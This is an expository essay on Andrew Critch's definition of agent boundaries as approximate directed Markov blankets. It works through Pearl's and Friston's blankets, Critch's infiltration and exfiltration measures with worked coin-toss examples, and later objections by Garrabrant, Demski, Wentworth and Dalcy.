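# Critch's definition of agent boundaries as directed Markov blankets

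## Markov blankets from Pearl to Friston, and what Critch wanted from them

An agent boundary is the layer that separates the inside of a living system from the rest of the world, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. Andrew Critch, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defined this idea mathematically in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an October 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. His definition is an approximate directed Markov blanket, which is roughly a layer that carries nearly all the influence between inside and outside, with one part carrying it inward and another outward. He wanted a definition precise enough to help in designing AI systems that respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole.

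The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as an aid to statistical reasoning. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later made it central to a theory of life, and by 2022 philosophers were arguing over whether this use was justified.

### Pearl's blanket

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. (A Bayesian network looks the same, but its arrows need only record statistical dependence.) *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts a textbook example of Pearl's. A house has an alarm that responds to movement, which a burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause. Power surges sometimes set the alarm off too. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and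 sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

If you learn that the cat is in the house, you should think it more likely that the alarm has gone off. But if you already know that something moved, news of the cat adds nothing, because the cat affects the alarm only by moving. The cat and the alarm are then conditionally independent given movement:

p(cat, alarm | movement) = p(cat | movement) × p(alarm | movement)

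Conditional mutual information measures how far a situation departs from this. For variables X, Y and Z it is

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

and it gives the number of bits that X tells you about Y when you already know Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores surges. The cat is in on half of all evenings, and something moves on 90% of those evenings and 10% of the others. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if something moves and 0.1 if nothing does. The alarm then provides about 0.32 bits of information about the cat, but none if you already know whether anything moved. If the alarm also has a microphone, so that a cat lying still and mewing raises the chance of an alarm from 0.1 to 0.5, the conditional mutual information between cat and alarm given movement rises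 from zero to about 0.03 bits. Movement still accounts for nearly all of the link between cat and alarm, with a small leak. Critch's definition relies on a graded measure of this kind, since no real membrane is perfect.

The Markov blanket of a node is the smallest set of other nodes that, once you know them, makes everything else in the graph useless for estimating it. It consists of the node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. For movement, that means the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge looks out of place, since surges have nothing to do with movement. It belongs because of the alarm: if you know that the alarm went off and that there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. John's phone call has a smaller blanket, just the alarm and his tinnitus. (Pearl let "blanket" cover any shielding set and called the smallest one a Markov boundary,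 a distinction that later authors mostly dropped.)

Statisticians use Markov blankets to save work. When they estimate one variable in a network of thousands, they can ignore everything outside its blanket. This use doesn't imply that the blanket is a physical object in the system being modeled.

### Friston's blanket

Friston began from a different problem, how a living thing keeps itself going in a changing environment. His answer, the free energy principle, is that it must minimise a quantity called variational free energy, which sets a ceiling on surprise. Surprise here is the improbability of what the organism senses, −ln p(y). If x stands for the hidden state of the world and q(x) for the organism's guess about it, then

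F = D( q(x) ‖ p(x | y) ) − ln p(y)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess lies from the best one available given the evidence. D is never negative, so F is never below the surprise. An organism can bring F down by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting to change what it senses. A cold animal can revise its estimate of the temperature, or it can walk into the sun. Friston calls the combination active inference. The word "energy" is an analogy with statistical physics, as Bruineberg and colleagues explain in a preprint of their article. F is a quantity of information and has nothing directly to do with calories.

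To apply any of this, one has to say which part of the world is the organism, and Friston used Markov blankets to do so. His 2013 paper "Life as we know it" simulates a primordial soup of particles that drift in a viscous fluid and affect one another at short range. A third of them have no electrochemical influence on the others. After running the simulation, Friston recorded which particles influenced which and took the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He found their blanket using Pearl's definition and classed everything else as external. He then split the blanket into sensory states, which have external states as parents, and active states, which do not. In a picture of the soup, the sensory and active particles surround the internal ones and look much like a cell membrane.

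In the scheme that grew out of this work, external states influence internal states through sensory states, and internal states influence external states through active states. No arrow runs directly from internal to sensory states, or from external to active states.

### Map and territory

Bruineberg and colleagues object to the move from a statistical tool to a claim about physical systems. They argue that Friston and his followers came to treat Pearl's blanket, a feature of the model, as a feature of the world, like a map reader who takes contour lines for objects in the landscape. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical border a "Friston blanket", so that nobody uses the tool's credibility to support claims about the border.

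Some of their evidence is about wording. In 2018 Micah Allen and Friston wrote that an organism's boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, which is harmless, but a page later they wrote that the organism's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Their stronger argument is that blankets can fall in the wrong place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's own brain can fire the same neurons. If that command is the internal state, its blanket includes its children's other parents, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's interface with the world. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because the blanket then includes a passer-by who kicks the leg.

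They also argue that a blanket's location depends on the model. In the soup, Friston counted electrochemical influences and ignored Newtonian ones, and the choice of eight internal nodes was largely arbitrary. A different threshold would have given a different blanket. A finer-grained model may only postpone the problem, since one can nearly always find a cause closer to the brain than whatever the fingertip touches. Marco Facchin, in a commentary printed with the article, adds that the approach is circular, because nobody can identify a system's blanket without first choosing which variables make up the system. Requiring that the system also minimise free energy doesn't help much, because researchers have described even a Watt governor, the spinning regulator on a steam engine, as a free-energy minimiser, and few people want to call it alive.

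If these arguments work, and the knee example seems hard to answer, the mathematics alone cannot determine where an organism ends. Anyone who wants to use it for that must add and defend premises about how the model relates to the world.

Of the commentaries, which filled about 45 pages of the journal, the most useful here is *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* by Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022). They welcome the distinction between using blankets as instruments and using them to say what exists, but they place interpretations on a continuum between the two instead of drawing a sharp line. That seems right, since a weather front, for example, is both a line that forecasters draw and something people can feel.

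Even if there is a continuum, we still have to decide where a given blanket falls on it. Lincoln Colling, another commentator, looks to physical mechanisms to help decide. Pendulum clocks side by side on one wall fall into step, while clocks on opposite walls do not. The equations for synchrony describe the clocks that synchronize very well, but to predict which clocks will, we need to know that vibrations travel through the wall. By the same reasoning, a blanket drawn at the skin must be justified by some fact about skin.

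Friston also replied, in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), where he took up three questions: whether Pearl and Friston blankets are different things, whether people use blankets to make claims about what exists, and whether any blanket is privileged over the rest. Critch's project depends most on the last question, because two parties can hardly respect a boundary unless they have picked the same one.

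### A boundary that both sides can see

Critch came to the subject from game theory. On the index page of his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he began with an idea missing from the foundations of game theory and moved through what he saw as problems in effective altruism and gaps in AI alignment to existential risk. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, posted on 26 July, Critch (2022) identified the missing idea as boundaries. He wrote that living systems need and maintain them, but that most formal accounts of rational agents represent agents by their preferences and leave this out.

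The omission matters in bargaining. John Nash's well-known solution to a two-person bargain picks the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities and d₁ and d₂ are what each gets if the talks fail. The pair of fallback values is called the disagreement point. Suppose two people are dividing $100, care only about money, and walk away with nothing if they can't agree. The solution is $50 each. Now let the first threaten to destroy $40 worth of the other's property if the talks break down. The disagreement point moves to (0, −40), and the same formula gives $70 to the one making the threat and $30 to the other. Nash himself wrote about this difficulty in 1953: what happens outside a negotiation can depend on how people behave inside it.

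A fixed disagreement point needs protection, and Critch observed that for many people their home provides it, since they can leave the negotiation, go home and mind their own business. Preferences alone can't determine the disagreement point, because the standard axioms fix a utility function only up to scale and shift, so it has no natural zero. Critch proposed using boundaries to choose the point. If a strong physical membrane already separates the parties, each can retreat behind it. If not, a social convention may protect the membrane. If there is no such convention, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing what position they would be in, to respect each other's membranes.

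In this sense, boundaries come before preferences for Critch. By a boundary he meant something that separates a system from its surroundings in a way that "isn't an entirely subjective judgement" of the system itself, not merely a social norm or an arbitrary constraint. His examples include cell membranes, garden fences, firewalls and the separation of social groups, and in a short restatement Critch (2023) allowed the separated regions to lie in physical space or in an abstract one such as cyberspace. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he added that preserving boundaries can play a special part in bargaining because its meaning is relatively objective, or at least more than one party can check it. Mutual information and causation do not depend on any particular person's preferences. He thought there was probably a theorem that colonies of living systems tend to develop protocols for respecting boundaries,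 but he labelled that speculation.

The complaint about models is a problem for this plan. If a blanket's location depends on which variables a modeller picks, two neighbours disputing a boundary can each pick variables that put it where they want. Critch's definition avoids part of this problem by starting from a complete description of the world rather than a modeller's summary, but somebody still has to divide that description into an inside and an outside.

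### Where Critch parts from Friston

In a comment on Part 1, Jan Kulveit objected that Friston and researchers in autopoiesis, the study of systems that produce and maintain themselves, had understood the importance of boundaries for years. Critch agreed and said he had been writing about what economics and game theory lacked. By October he described his picture of the physical world as very similar to Friston's. But he found Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he built his own definition from scratch using Pearl's causal graphs.

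He also thought it a crucial mistake to treat a living system as a minimiser of free energy. He argued that many organisms are satisficers, which settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A defender of Friston could answer that almost any behaviour minimises some quantity if one can choose the quantity freely. The Watt governor suggests that this is true but a weak defence.

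Critch next objected that the theory overlooks gains from collective bargaining, through which organisms can conserve energy and spend it on other goals. As worded, this seems to confuse the theory's free energy with ordinary energy, since saving calories does not in itself lower an animal's surprise. A better objection, which Critch did not develop, is that a theory in which each organism minimises a single quantity leaves little obvious room for the arbitrary goals over which organisms strike deals.

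For Critch's purposes, the most important disagreement with active inference is over why organisms persist. He held that they exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they keep surprise low. Someone who emigrates faces years of surprises but keeps making decisions. This example isn't decisive, since active inference also credits organisms with seeking out information. A stronger example is a person sedated in a quiet, dark room, who encounters few surprises but makes no decisions. Critch concluded that active inference was not quite the right concept for treating respect for boundaries as a moral precept. *Markov blankets and the preformationist assumption*, another of the 2022 commentaries, is closer to his view. It describes an organism's boundary as something that ongoing processes, including metabolism, produce and maintain.

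Critch came across *Active Inference*, a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, only after finishing his second draft. Page 44 has a diagram nearly identical to his own, with a Markov blanket between the inside and the outside, and the book also treats communities as having boundaries. He found the similarity encouraging. It is weaker evidence than a fully independent discovery would be, since he already knew Friston's work in outline, and a reader pointed out under the post that the 2013 paper had contained a similar four-way division. Friston's internal states correspond closely to what Critch calls the viscera, sensory states to the passive boundary, active states to the active boundary, and external states to the environment.

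## The definition of October 2022, step by step

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system by four conditions. It is

(a) a part of the world, with

(b) a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from the rest of the world, so that causes on one side have effects on the other almost entirely by way of the boundary, where

(c) the boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward, and

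(d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

Condition (d) builds in his view of why organisms persist, which he calls "survival of the survivalists".

### Dividing the world into four

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process whose future depends on its past only through its present. At each time step the world is in some state W, the complete description of the world mentioned earlier, and a transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. A probability distribution over starting states then fixes the probability of every possible history. Critch deliberately leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but neither seems likely to matter much to where a cell or a person ends.

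Critch then splits W into the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary. The split must be a bijection, so each state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of values for V, A, P and E, and each combination corresponds to exactly one state.

The variables describe features of the world and don't have to occupy separate regions of space. The position of your hand is mostly active, since your nervous system sets it, while the temperature of its skin on a cold day is mostly passive. Scott Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes sorting the world's objects into inside and outside from factoring its state into separate properties. Critch replied that he wanted his term to cover social boundaries, which are often hard to describe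 by sorting particles. A company's active boundary might include its outgoing orders, and its passive boundary might include its incoming invoices, wherever the computers that store them are.

Critch's construction resembles the one in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which represents a situation by a set of acts open to an agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of act and state. For example, a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun, faces a table with two rows and three columns. Critch describes his formalism as much like a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent further divided into boundary and viscera. A Cartesian frame idealises agent and environment as cleanly separate, whereas Critch measures how far real systems fall short of that.

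### Measuring leaks

A causal diagram linking each of the four variables at one step to each of the four at the next has sixteen possible arrows. A perfect boundary rules out four of them: E to V, E to A, V to P and V to E. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 post that restates Critch's idea in plain language, gives everyday examples. Shining a light at somebody affects their eyes, which then affect their brain. In the other direction, people can't read your mind, so they learn what you think from what you say and do. No real boundary is perfect, and the post mentions airborne viruses and brain waves that spread beyond the skull.

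Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. With a prime for the next time step, his definitions are

infiltration = Agg I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

exfiltration = Agg I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

where Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number. Infiltration is the number of bits that the environment would tell you about the system's next interior state and action if you already knew its present interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the interior would tell you about the system's next perceptions and the next state of the environment if you already knew everything outside the viscera. Garrabrant's gloss on the two directions is that keeping outside control out protects free will and keeping information in protects privacy.

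Critch allows Agg to be an average, an average that gives less weight to later steps, or a maximum. A single stab wound in eighty years barely changes an average but can set the maximum.

These measures are similar in form to transfer entropy, which researchers already use to study dynamical systems. *The problem of infinite information flow* defines transfer entropy, for influence from U to V, as I(V′; U | V). Infiltration is the same kind of quantity, conditioned on more variables.

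### A world made of coin tosses

A toy world shows how the measures behave. Let V, A, P and E be one bit each. E is a fair coin, tossed afresh at every step, and the other three follow simple rules:

P′ = E,  V′ = P,  A′ = V

The system perceives each toss one step late, takes it in, and then acts on it. V, A and P together determine V′ and A′, so E adds no information about them and infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because P′ is a copy of E and the next toss is random regardless of V.

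Now make the boundary leak. At each step, V copies E directly with probability q and copies P otherwise. Suppose you know P. V′ will differ from it only if V copies E and E happens to disagree with P, which has probability q/2. Your uncertainty about V′ is therefore h(q/2) bits, where

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. Then somebody tells you E. Half the time E agrees with P, and you know V′ for certain. The other half, V′ equals E with probability q, and you are left with h(q) bits of uncertainty. On average that is h(q)/2, so

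infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2

At q = 0.1 this comes to 0.286 − 0.234, or about 0.052 bits. At q = 1, when V always copies the environment directly, it is 1 bit.

Information leaks in the other direction if q is 0 again and the environment has a second bit, M, which copies V at every step. A, P and the whole environment together give no information about V, because V holds the toss from two steps ago and nothing outside the viscera records that toss. V determines M′, so exfiltration is 1 bit. If M copied A instead, the same information would reach the environment a step later, but through the system's action, so exfiltration would be zero.

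Both measures depend on which histories are likely. If the coin always landed heads, V could copy it directly at every step and infiltration would still be zero, because a constant carries no information. An observer can find hidden leaks only if the environment varies.

Continuous quantities cause a different difficulty, because even a tiny influence can carry infinitely many bits. Suppose that V′ = P + 0.001 × E, with no noise, and that E can take any value in some range. Anyone who knew P and V′ exactly could calculate E to any number of decimal places. *The problem of infinite information flow* calls the jump from zero bits to infinitely many a "zero-infinity dichotomy". Adding noise makes the amount finite. If E follows a bell curve and V′ also receives bell-curve noise with the same spread as E, infiltration drops to less than a millionth of a bit. Critch's transition function can include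 randomness but doesn't have to, and in a continuous world "approximately" means little without some noise or a limit on precision.

### Decision rules and how well they fit

For condition (d), Critch defines a decision rule as any function

r : V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

where Δ(V × A) is the set of probability distributions over interior states and actions. Given the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions, the rule assigns a probability to each thing the viscera and actions might do next. It takes no input from E, and that is the sense in which the system decides for itself. One rule of this form would update the system's beliefs using Bayes' theorem, store the result in V′, and pick at random among the actions with nearly the highest expected utility.

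The formal conditions seem weak enough to make a pebble a living system, unless one restricts which rules count as decisions. A pebble has an interior and a surface, and the rule "stay much as you are" has the right form and predicts a pebble's behavior extremely well.

Description error measures how badly a rule describes what really happens. Critch requires only that it be zero exactly when the rule gives the true probabilities regardless of the environment's state. He suggests using either the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the rule to the truth or an average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With either, if a rule has zero error at every step, infiltration must be zero.

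The Kullback–Leibler version supports a stronger statement. Let T be the true distribution of (V′, A′) given V, A, P and E. Let r* be the distribution given V, A and P alone, which is the system's behaviour averaged over whatever the environment might be doing. For any rule r,

log₂ (T / r) = log₂ (T / r*) + log₂ (r* / r)

and if you average both sides over everything that can happen at that step, you get

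average D(T ‖ r) = I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P ) + average D(r* ‖ r)

The left side is the description error. The right side is the sum of the infiltration at that step and the misfit between the rule and the system's average behaviour. Since the misfit is never negative, the error is at least as large as the infiltration, so if a rule has a small error, the infiltration must also be small.

In the leaky coin world with q = 0.1, the best rule gives a 95% chance that V′ will equal P, and its error is the 0.052 bits of infiltration. An overconfident rule that gives a 99% chance adds about 0.06 bits of misfit, for a total of about 0.11. A rule that treats the match as certain has infinite error, because it gives zero probability to a mismatch, which sometimes happens. That infinite error is a reason to consider the Wasserstein version, though it requires a meaningful distance between the system's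 states.

Critch stresses that the error measures how well the rule predicts the system, so a system that predictably makes bad decisions can still have a low error.

The environment has a counterpart, which Critch calls a situation rule:

s : A × P × E → Δ(P × E)

It predicts the next perceptions and environment without using the viscera. Its error is at least as large as the exfiltration, by the same algebra with the roles swapped.

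### Survival as a rule that stays true

Critch calls a decision rule a good fit for a period if the average or maximum of its description error over that period is small. This requires the boundary to stay fairly intact throughout and the system's own choices to keep the rule valid. For example, you could predict a moth well with the rule that it always flies toward light, until it flew into a candle. Once the flame kills the moth, nothing is left that follows the rule, so the rule is a poor fit for any period that runs much past that point.

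The actions a system takes under its rule change the world, and those changes affect whether the rule still describes the system well. A surviving system is one whose rule leads to a future in which the same rule still holds. Critch calls this a fixed-point-like constraint, since a fixed point in mathematics is a value that a function leaves unchanged.

The circularity is harmless because you don't need to know beforehand whether the system survives. You propose a division of the world and a rule, calculate the errors over some period, and check whether they stay small. But survival in this sense is always relative to a period, so the moth that flies into a candle still counts as surviving over any period that ends before it reaches the flame.

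The rule r can stay the same while a person changes a great deal, because it covers changes to the viscera, V, as well as actions. Somebody who reads a book and switches careers may follow the same r throughout, with the new beliefs stored in V, but a severe head injury probably changes r.

Survival also depends on the environment. If a situation rule fits well over a period, exfiltration is low and the environment does nothing to invalidate the rule. Critch calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and suggests this as a definition of having a niche, an idea he had earlier applied to jobs. An organism can survive only if its decision rule and its situation rule each leave the other valid.

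### Crossings that are not violations

Living things sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's rule keep operating, and Bailey's rule leads Bailey to open up too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A crossing violates a boundary when it bypasses the system's own decision rule. In *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post about norms that civilizations might share without ever meeting, Critch describes respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

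Infiltration alone can't distinguish influence the system lets in from influence forced on it. In the coin world, if V copies E directly when A = 1 and copies P otherwise, A acts as a gate that the system opens. The gate is open half the time, and infiltration is half a bit. An intruder who forced about 70% of tosses straight into V, whatever the system did, would produce nearly the same infiltration. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the crossing depended on the system's own action. Another option is to count whatever comes through an open gate as a perception, which would remove the infiltration but require a definition of an open gate.

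### Do such norms emerge on their own?

Critch speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop protocols for respecting boundaries. He relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but can't arrange a place will probably both try the Eiffel Tower. Critch thinks respect for boundaries may stand out similarly, because people can state the norm without referring to anyone's particular tastes.

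Critch's example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and the report as an unusually direct account of how such an intelligence should treat humans. But the report followed scandals in which researchers had ignored their subjects' autonomy, so it is better evidence that people can agree on the norm than that the norm arises without conflict.

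*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post from May 2023, tries to supply a mechanism from game theory. It describes "angle shooting" in poker, in which a player pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to learn from the others' reactions. Players who dislike this can move to another table, so honest tables should do better, much as groups of cooperators do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is plausible when people are free to leave, but prey can't choose to live among predators that respect their boundaries. The example also fits Critch's definition badly, because the victim sees the false bet through ordinary perception and reveals information through an ordinary action, so neither infiltration nor exfiltration need occur.

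Critch developed the argument much further in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). There he defines stealing, roughly, as violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what. He then asks how members of a vast range of civilizations would answer if they had to call stealing good or bad and were all trying to give the same answer. The case for "bad" is short, since any complex system needs some of its internal arrangements to stay in place, while the case for "good" needs contrived assumptions. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so they should converge on "bad".

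This is a reasonable argument about what the participants would say, but it doesn't establish the 2022 conjecture, which was about how living systems come to behave. Critch himself separates recognising a norm from following it. He calls the resulting principle "theorem-like" but doesn't prove a theorem. An earlier reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the role it gives to boundaries somewhat plausible, but noted that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models to support it. The 2026 definition of stealing also leaves out stable predation and parasitism, which are among the most common ways for one organism to breach another's boundary.

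## Objections to the definition and attempts to repair it, 2022 to 2026

Scott Garrabrant raised the first detailed objections to Critch's definition in the comments under the post, which he called his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in a year. He had been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, since a boundary that screens off the inside from the outside also screens off the outside from the inside. He already knew this was a mistake, and he learned from Critch's arrows how much it mattered. But he doubted that a boundary splits cleanly into an active and a passive part, that physical nodes are the right building blocks, and that the whole model should use a single clock. He admitted that in most cases he didn't know how to build the alternative he wanted.

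### Features that both sides control

Garrabrant suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing in from the environment. Together, the two parts cover the boundary, but they may overlap.

Critch replied that one could sort the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose the viscera alone provide 0.2 bits of information about a feature, the environment alone 0.6 bits, and the two together 1 bit. The viscera add 0.2 bits if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so they get 0.3. The environment gets the other 0.7, so the feature is passive.

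Garrabrant conceded that a rule like this always produces a split, but he doubted that the results would be natural categories, because some features will seem to be controlled by both sides or neither. An example using Critch's own formulas supports this doubt. Let V and E be independent coin tosses that affect only one feature of the boundary, which becomes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither toss alone gives any information about the feature, but together they determine it, so each has a Shapley value of half a bit. Classifying the feature as active produces 1 bit of infiltration, because it depends on E, and classifying it as passive produces 1 bit of exfiltration, because it depends on V. The height of the clasped hands in a handshake is a milder case of the same problem. Letting the active and passive parts overlap would avoid the problem, but then a decision rule could no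 longer predict the whole active boundary from V, A and P.

### One clock for everything

Garrabrant objected to the clock on the grounds that time, like boundaries, is mostly a matter of which events screen off which others. He thought anyone building a theory of boundaries should therefore be especially careful about taking time for granted.

Recording a world less often can make ordinary perception count as infiltration. In the coin world, P copies E, V copies P and A copies V. Each copy takes one step, and infiltration is zero when every step is recorded. If only every second step is recorded, a toss has time to pass from E through P into V between one record and the next. E then determines the next recorded V, about which the current recorded V, A and P give no information, so infiltration is 1 bit.

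The steps must therefore be shorter than the fastest passage through the boundary, which is awkward if the same time step has to work for both a cell and a country. Another commenter noticed that messages are slow in Critch's model. A message goes from one agent's actions to the other's perceptions, then to the other's actions, and then to the first agent's perceptions, so a reply takes at least three steps.

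The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, later also preferred a partial order of causes to a global clock. A partial order records which events can influence which others and leaves all other pairs unordered. In the coin world, the test would be whether every causal path from E to V passes through P, and the answer wouldn't depend on how often anyone observed the world.

### Agents that move

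Garrabrant wanted viscera and boundaries to be features of the world instead of sets of physical nodes. In 2023, the alignment researcher Abram Demski made the reason clearer by arguing that Markov blankets can't track things that move through space. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* summarised his doubts as a fictional conversation and included a note that three other alignment researchers strongly disagreed. In November, Demski (2023) gave the full argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* and credited it to Sam Eisenstat.

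Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a long row of cells and, at each step, moves one cell left or right depending on a random signal. The causal graph has a node for each cell at each moment, and no fixed set of these nodes contains the agent and only the agent. After one step the agent is in cell −1 or cell 1. If you count both nodes as inside the blanket, one of them always holds something other than the agent, and if you count only one, you miss the agent half the time. After ten steps the agent could be in any of eleven cells, and even the most likely one holds it only about a quarter of the time.

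Watching where the agent goes and drawing the blanket there doesn't work, because a blanket describes which variables would be informative to somebody who doesn't yet know their values. If you already know every value, no variable is informative, so any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. Demski also considered a graph with a node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, but whoever draws that graph has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

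John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also works with Markov blankets, replied that the argument works only against what he called structural Markov blankets, sets of nodes that cut a causal graph in two. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including one calculated from many nodes, such as the agent's skin temperature. He had sketched this idea in a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, where he admitted that he could not fully explain how such variables track a moving thing.

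He then added his own concern that anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that you can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But he accepted that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal graph, and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

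Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, because a variable that isn't tied to the causal graph may lose properties we want. Demski guessed that these included the causal meaning of input and output, which Critch needs. For example, you could change the light falling on the agent by switching on a lamp or by moving the agent into the sun, and the two might have very different effects. Statistical independence alone doesn't determine which of them counts as changing the input.

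A reader suggested that Critch's definition already avoids the problem, because his boundary is a function of the whole state of the world and can be located in different places in different states. Demski thought this was probably equivalent to Wentworth's proposal. He also doubted that Critch should have used the name "Markov blanket" for something only approximate.

The reader seems to be right, as a small change to the row of cells shows. Put a lamp in every cell and let chance turn each one on or off afresh at every step. Let E be the list of lamps, A the agent's position, P the last lamp it saw, and V one bit of memory. These four variables describe the world completely. Their rules are

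P′ = E[A],  V′ = P,  A′ = A + 1 if V = 1, otherwise A − 1

where E[A] is the lamp in the agent's present cell. V, A and P determine V′ and A′, so infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because P′ depends only on the lamps and the agent's position, and the next lamps are random. The boundary is perfect even though the agent wanders and no fixed set of cells contains it. It also has clear inputs and outputs, since changing a lamp and moving the agent are changes to different variables.

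The argument doesn't refute Critch's definition, but it shows how much depends on the choice of variables. In this example, I could just as well have been a designer who knew where the agent was and wrote its position into A by hand.

 

Critch allows any function to map states of the world to the definition's variables and gives no method for finding a good one. The variables also need values in every state of the world, and it isn't obvious what value A, the active boundary, should have once the agent has died or split in two.

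### Worlds that are too quiet

In August 2024 Dalcy, another LessWrong writer, objected to the definition's use of probabilities. Dalcy had been planning to look for boundaries in Lenia, a family of artificial worlds in which smooth patterns drift across a screen. Infiltration depends on the probability of each possible history, and in an artificial world someone has to choose those probabilities.

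If every history contained only one glider, a pattern that travels steadily in some direction, the world would be so simple that many arbitrary ways of dividing it would leak very little. Dalcy called this "accidental boundary-ness". If the histories also included bullets and other patterns, most of these divisions should fail, and the glider's edge should stand out because the glider survives. But the choice of what to include seems subjective. If most histories began in states that dissolve into noise, hardly anything would have a boundary.

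Dalcy allowed that the physical world may have one true distribution that everyone could agree on. Even with that distribution, infiltration can be zero when E directly affects V. Suppose E is set randomly to 0 or 1 at the start and never changes, P always equals E, and V copies E directly. Knowing P means knowing E, so E adds no further information and infiltration is zero. If V copied P instead, every history would have the same probability, so observation alone could not distinguish the two arrangements. Flipping E while holding P fixed would distinguish them, because V would change only if it copied E directly.

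For example, an implant might send a camera's picture straight to a person's brain while the person's eyes see the same scene. As long as the pictures match, the implant does not increase infiltration, although whoever controls it could change the picture at any time.

Critch's transition function covers every possible state, so it determines what V would do if E were different. The measure loses this information because it averages only over histories that occur. It could average over experiments instead, but somebody would have to choose them, and a set that includes opening the skull will make any brain's boundary look leaky. Dalcy proposed relying on the stable mechanisms in the world. For example, if a Lenia world contains a gun that fires in random directions, being shot at is a realistic test. This narrows the choice, but somebody still has to specify the mechanisms.

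### Finding agents by experiment

Dalcy recommended building on the method in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which a group mostly at DeepMind had published two months before Critch's post. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it perfectly is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

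Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left.

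Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one variable at a time and records which others respond. Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. It keeps adapting to the cheese's location as long as its choice can affect whether it gets the cheese.

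Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents choose the best available option after every intervention, which fits badly with Critch's view that many organisms settle for good enough. The procedure also classes some systems differently from Critch's definition. It doesn't count a thermostat as an agent by itself, because the thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but it does count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. Critch's conditions concern how a system persists and don't require it to adapt in this way.

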